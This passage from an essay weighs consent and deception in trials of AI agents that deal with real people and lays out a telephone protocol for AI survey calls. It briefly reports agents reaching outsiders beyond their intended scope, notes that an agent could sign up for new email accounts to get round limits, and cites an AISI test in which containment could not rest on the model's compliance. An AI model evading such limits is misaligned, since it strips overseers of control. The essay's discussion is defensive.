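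Paid participants are better, though those in Zhou and colleagues' study were playing customers from written instructions, with no real flight at stake. Tests with paid participants can show whether an agent completes a task with people, but not whether a busy stranger would bother to answer it.

Health researchers have years of experience deciding what to hide in studies that use simulated patients, actors who bring an invented complaint to a clinic or pharmacy. Some researchers test staff covertly because records and staff's own accounts can be incomplete or wrong, as Collins, Moles and colleagues (2020) explain in *Ethical considerations for mystery shopper studies of pharmaceutical sales*. But many of these studies hide only part of the plan. *Evaluation of Academic Detailing Programme on Childhood Diarrhoea Management* reports that providers in Nepal agreed by telephone to three visits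 from a simulated client. For *The Quality of Counseling for Headache OTC Medications in German Community Pharmacies*, researchers did not ask for consent but wrote to every pharmacy beforehand to say that visits would take place some time in 2020.

Limits on an agent have to work even if it ignores its instructions. After the complaint about the email to Rob Pike, Willison first thought that the AI Village should disable its agents' email accounts, then realised that an agent with a web browser could register for a new one. AISI concluded from its own incident that containment should not rely on the model to stay within its boundaries. The team needs to block every route by which the agent could reach people outside the trial, and to monitor any it leaves open.

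### Five kinds of trial

In the first trial, of a customer-service agent, the company is the user and its customers are the targets. Customers have come for help, so the company can ask for ordinary consent at the start of a chat and offer a human to those who refuse. It should assign customers to the agent or a human before asking, and keep those who refuse in the count. The company could avoid asking customers anything by checking only whether the agent changed the right database entry, but Zhou and colleagues found that such automatic scores had little to do with how people rated the service.

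When an agent writes to strangers for a user, the user's consent does not cover the recipients. The first message should say that an AI wrote it, on whose behalf and for which study, and give a human contact. Someone on the team should also read each message before it goes out, because the email to Pike infuriated him even though it disclosed the AI. Drafts the reviewer rejects should count as the agent's failures, so that the review doesn't make the agent look better than it is. The team can ask recipients for deferred consent before analysing the wording of their replies.

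A team that wants to study covert persuasion in a forum can usually build an imitation of one. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel* (2026) used a browser extension to show consenting participants an invented Reddit post with invented comments. They believed it was live, but nothing they typed reached Reddit. If participants have agreed to be deceived, a team could put an AI persuader among the commenters. Adding human persuaders for comparison takes more organising because enough people must be online together. Hackenburg and colleagues opened their experiments for only four hours at a time for this reason. A team that needs people arguing about opinions they chose to post should ask a forum's moderators for permission and use only posts whose authors have opted in.

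An agent that bargains with businesses can cost them money and take up their time. A standing panel fits this kind of trial best, and the agent should negotiate only for things the team intends to buy. The team can refund the discount afterwards but should not announce the refund beforehand, because sellers who expected one would concede more easily. The panel's consent form therefore has to say that the team will withhold some facts about payment.

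A capability test with open internet access doesn't need to involve strangers, so the right protection is to keep the agent away from them. The team can give the agent copies of websites and a local store of software, and follow AISI's new rules on internet access. The team should also check the instructions it gives the agent, because in some of AISI's runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task by permitted means.

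There is a reasonable case for testing agents on the open internet, because real attackers have access to it and a closed test may understate what a model can do. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Scientific American that AISI's experiment was "good science and reasonable practice", but that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Martin thought several other companies' incidents also shared a lack of monitoring. If a test needs open access, someone must be able to see and cut off the agent's actions as they happen, and the team needs a plan for informing anyone the agent reaches.

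| Trial | Best-fitting design | Realism lost | Respect secured | When not to run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service agent | Ordinary consent at the start, with a human available | Customers may be more patient or more wary than usual | They can refuse and still get help | A mistake could cost customers something the company can't restore |
| Agent writing to strangers for a user | Ordinary consent from the user; AI and research notice to recipients; deferred consent for their replies | Fewer or different replies; no rapid exchanges | A person checks each message, and recipients can stop the contact | The user would not have sent the message, or the recipient has a policy against it |
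| Covert persuasion in a forum | Agreed deception in an imitation forum; otherwise moderators' permission and opt-in posts | Participants know about the research and may care less about the topic | No unsuspecting member becomes a subject | Moderators refuse, or the agent needs an invented life story |
| Agent bargaining with businesses | Broad consent from a panel, with agreed deception about payment | Some sellers suspect a test | Sellers choose to join and get a real sale | The team has no intention of buying, or can't stop the agent inventing rival offers |
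| Capability test with open internet access | Containment, with notification if it fails | The agent can't use everything a real attacker could | Strangers stay out of the test | Nobody is watching live, or nobody can cut the agent off |

### A telephone protocol

In March 2026 the AI engineer Matt Cortland used a voice agent called Rachel to phone more than 3,000 Irish pubs and ask the price of a pint of Guinness. Tech.eu's *Meet Rachel* (2026) reports that 2,052 pubs answered and over 1,000 gave a price. The agent confirmed that it was an AI if asked, but only a handful of people seemed to realise. Cortland had dropped an early script in which the agent repeated the price, because the longer calls gave people time to get suspicious. One kitchen worker went behind the bar to look up the price. Cortland later apologised to "everyone I tortured", although one pub owner called it "a good laugh".

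The project cost about €200, or roughly 10 cents per answered call. At that price, a caller has almost no financial reason to be careful with other people's time.

Suppose a university wants to know what share of small businesses will deal with a caller that identifies itself as an AI. The agent will speak to 2,000 businesses for up to four minutes each, which could take about 133 hours of strangers' time in total. It will ask for the prices of three common services for a regional price survey that the university will publish, so it doesn't have to pose as a customer. The researchers will hide only the fact that they are also studying how people respond to the agent. A study of volunteers can't answer this question, because a business owner who would hang up on an AI would probably ignore an invitation to talk to one.

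The team first has to justify the number of calls. If about 60 per cent of businesses cooperate, 500 calls would measure that share to within about 4.3 percentage points, and 2,000 calls to within 2.1. The extra 1,500 calls would halve the margin of error but take another 100 hours of strangers' time. The larger number is reasonable if the university needs a separate figure for each of four trades, with 500 calls in each. If it needs only one overall figure, it should call only 500 businesses.

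The team writes to each owner four weeks before the first call. The letter explains the price survey and says that an AI will call within the next three months, and that the university will also study the calls and explain the details afterwards. Owners can opt out by free phone call, web page or reply slip. About two-thirds of the pubs in the Guinness project answered, so a team that wants to reach 2,000 businesses might write to 3,300, expecting 300 to opt out and two-thirds of the rest to answer. If every owner spends a minute on the letter, the notice takes another 55 hours of their time, which the team should include when it reports the burden.

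Each call opens with the same recorded message, which explains that the caller is an AI working for the university and that the call is about prices and will last no more than four minutes. The message also says that researchers may listen and record, and that the person can refuse to be recorded or refuse the call. If the person says "no", "stop" or "I'm busy", separate software ends the call and blocks the number. If nobody answers, the agent may try once more on another day. It avoids each trade's busiest hours, because customers at the counter are bystanders whom the call could keep waiting.

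The agent may only ask about the listed services and clarify answers. It may not book, bargain, claim to be human, invent a name or life story, mention legal or health matters, or ask anyone to stop what they are doing to look up a price. A team member listens to every call live and can end it, so the agent never makes more calls at once than there are people listening. Listening takes the team 133 hours, as much time as the calls take from the people who answer them, and a team that finds this too much for itself will have trouble justifying asking it of strangers.

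The team begins with 50 pilot calls, then works in batches of 100. It stops at once if the agent denies being an AI, threatens someone or makes a false statement that someone might act on. It resumes only after the ethics committee has reviewed the cause. The team also pauses after six complaints in one batch. This rule would interrupt about 1.5 per cent of batches if 2 per cent of people complain, and about 94 per cent if 10 per cent complain.

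At the end of the call, another fixed recording tells the person that the university is also studying how people respond to AI callers. This step is modelled on a British study of how doctors' receptionists handle callers with stroke symptoms, described in *Receptionist rECognition and rEferral of PaTients with Stroke (RECEPTS) study* (Sheppard, Singh and colleagues, 2014). The actors who made those calls had no full script, because each call depended on what the receptionist said, but every call was to end with the receptionist being told that it was part of a study and needed no further action. In the telephone protocol, a named researcher also writes to the business within two days to correct any mistake the agent made and give a number for questions. The letter also explains the study to people who hung up early.

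In the letter, the team asks the business to give the person who answered the call a request for permission to keep the recording. If that person says no, or doesn't reply within 30 days, the team deletes the recording and transcript. It keeps only anonymous counts of whether the call succeeded and how long it lasted, and the committee must approve keeping them. The team stores telephone numbers separately and deletes them after sending out the results, except for a list of the businesses that never want another call.

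Everyone who answers gets €5, including people who hang up, so the payment doesn't reward cooperation. The opening recording doesn't mention it, because an offer of money from an unknown caller sounds like a scam. The payments total €10,000, 50 times what the Guinness project cost, and give the team a reason to make fewer calls.

The price survey could also affect businesses. In *A man used AI to call 3,000 Irish bartenders*, Angelo (2026) reports Cortland's account of a pub owner who cut the price of a pint by €0.40 after the index appeared. The cut helps drinkers but may hurt a small pub. The university should therefore publish averages by trade and area, and name a business only if its owner agrees.

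The protocol can be used only if an ethics committee waives consent for the hidden part of the study and the country allows an AI voice to call a business without prior consent. The United States often does not allow such calls.

### Two objections to the protocol

A defender of covert testing would say that the protocol tests agents under conditions that are rare outside research. Few companies will write to a business a month before their agents call, and fraudsters won't announce that they are using an AI. Owners who dislike AI will opt out, and the rest may warn their staff. *Variations in the quality of tuberculosis care in urban India* reports that ethics committees waived providers' consent for a study in two cities, partly because the providers met at association meetings and might have exposed the simulated patients. Shopkeepers on the same street also talk to each other, so they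 might expose a covert trial in the same way.

The opt-outs are less of a problem than this suggests, because the team can calculate how much they could change the result. Suppose 2,000 businesses answer and 1,200 of them, or 60 per cent, cooperate. If two-thirds of the 300 that opted out would have answered, the trial is missing 200 businesses. The true share would be about 55 per cent if none of those 200 would have cooperated, and about 64 per cent if all of them would have. The effect of the letter's warning is harder to correct for. The team can ask at the end of each call whether the person knew about the study, and compare those who did with those who did not, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

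The protocol is not designed to measure how many people a hidden AI would fool, and cannot do so. The defence of covert studies of discrimination or tuberculosis care doesn't extend to calls asking a hairdresser for prices, because a hairdresser has no duty to give them to an unknown caller.

Someone who insists on prior consent would reply that an owner's silence is not agreement, and that the employee who answers the phone may never have seen the letter. Krafft and colleagues cite a survey in which 22 per cent of researchers who study online cooperation thought informed consent was always necessary. It is also possible to ask first. The providers in Nepal agreed before the visits began, and Sheppard and colleagues planned to get written consent from a doctor and the manager at each practice.

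Asking for consent first would remove many of the people whose refusals the trial is meant to count. It would also take more of people's time. Sheppard and colleagues planned on recruiting about a quarter of the practices in their area. If a quarter of small businesses agreed, the university would have to ask 8,000 owners to recruit 2,000, and the letters alone would take 133 hours at a minute each. Even then, the owner would be agreeing on behalf of whoever answered. In the stroke study, managers told receptionists about the research, but the receptionists did not individually consent to the calls.

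In the telephone protocol, the person who answers learns within seconds that the caller is an AI, whom it works for and what it wants, and can end the call without giving a reason. For up to four minutes, they don't know that the university is also studying their response. A strict defender of consent can still call that a wrong, and the €5 does not undo it. An ethics committee that agrees should require the university to recruit businesses first and report a figure for willing businesses only. Any committee should require the same if the agent has to lie about its purpose or keep people on the line for 20 minutes, because the case for going without consent depends on the call being short and almost entirely honest.
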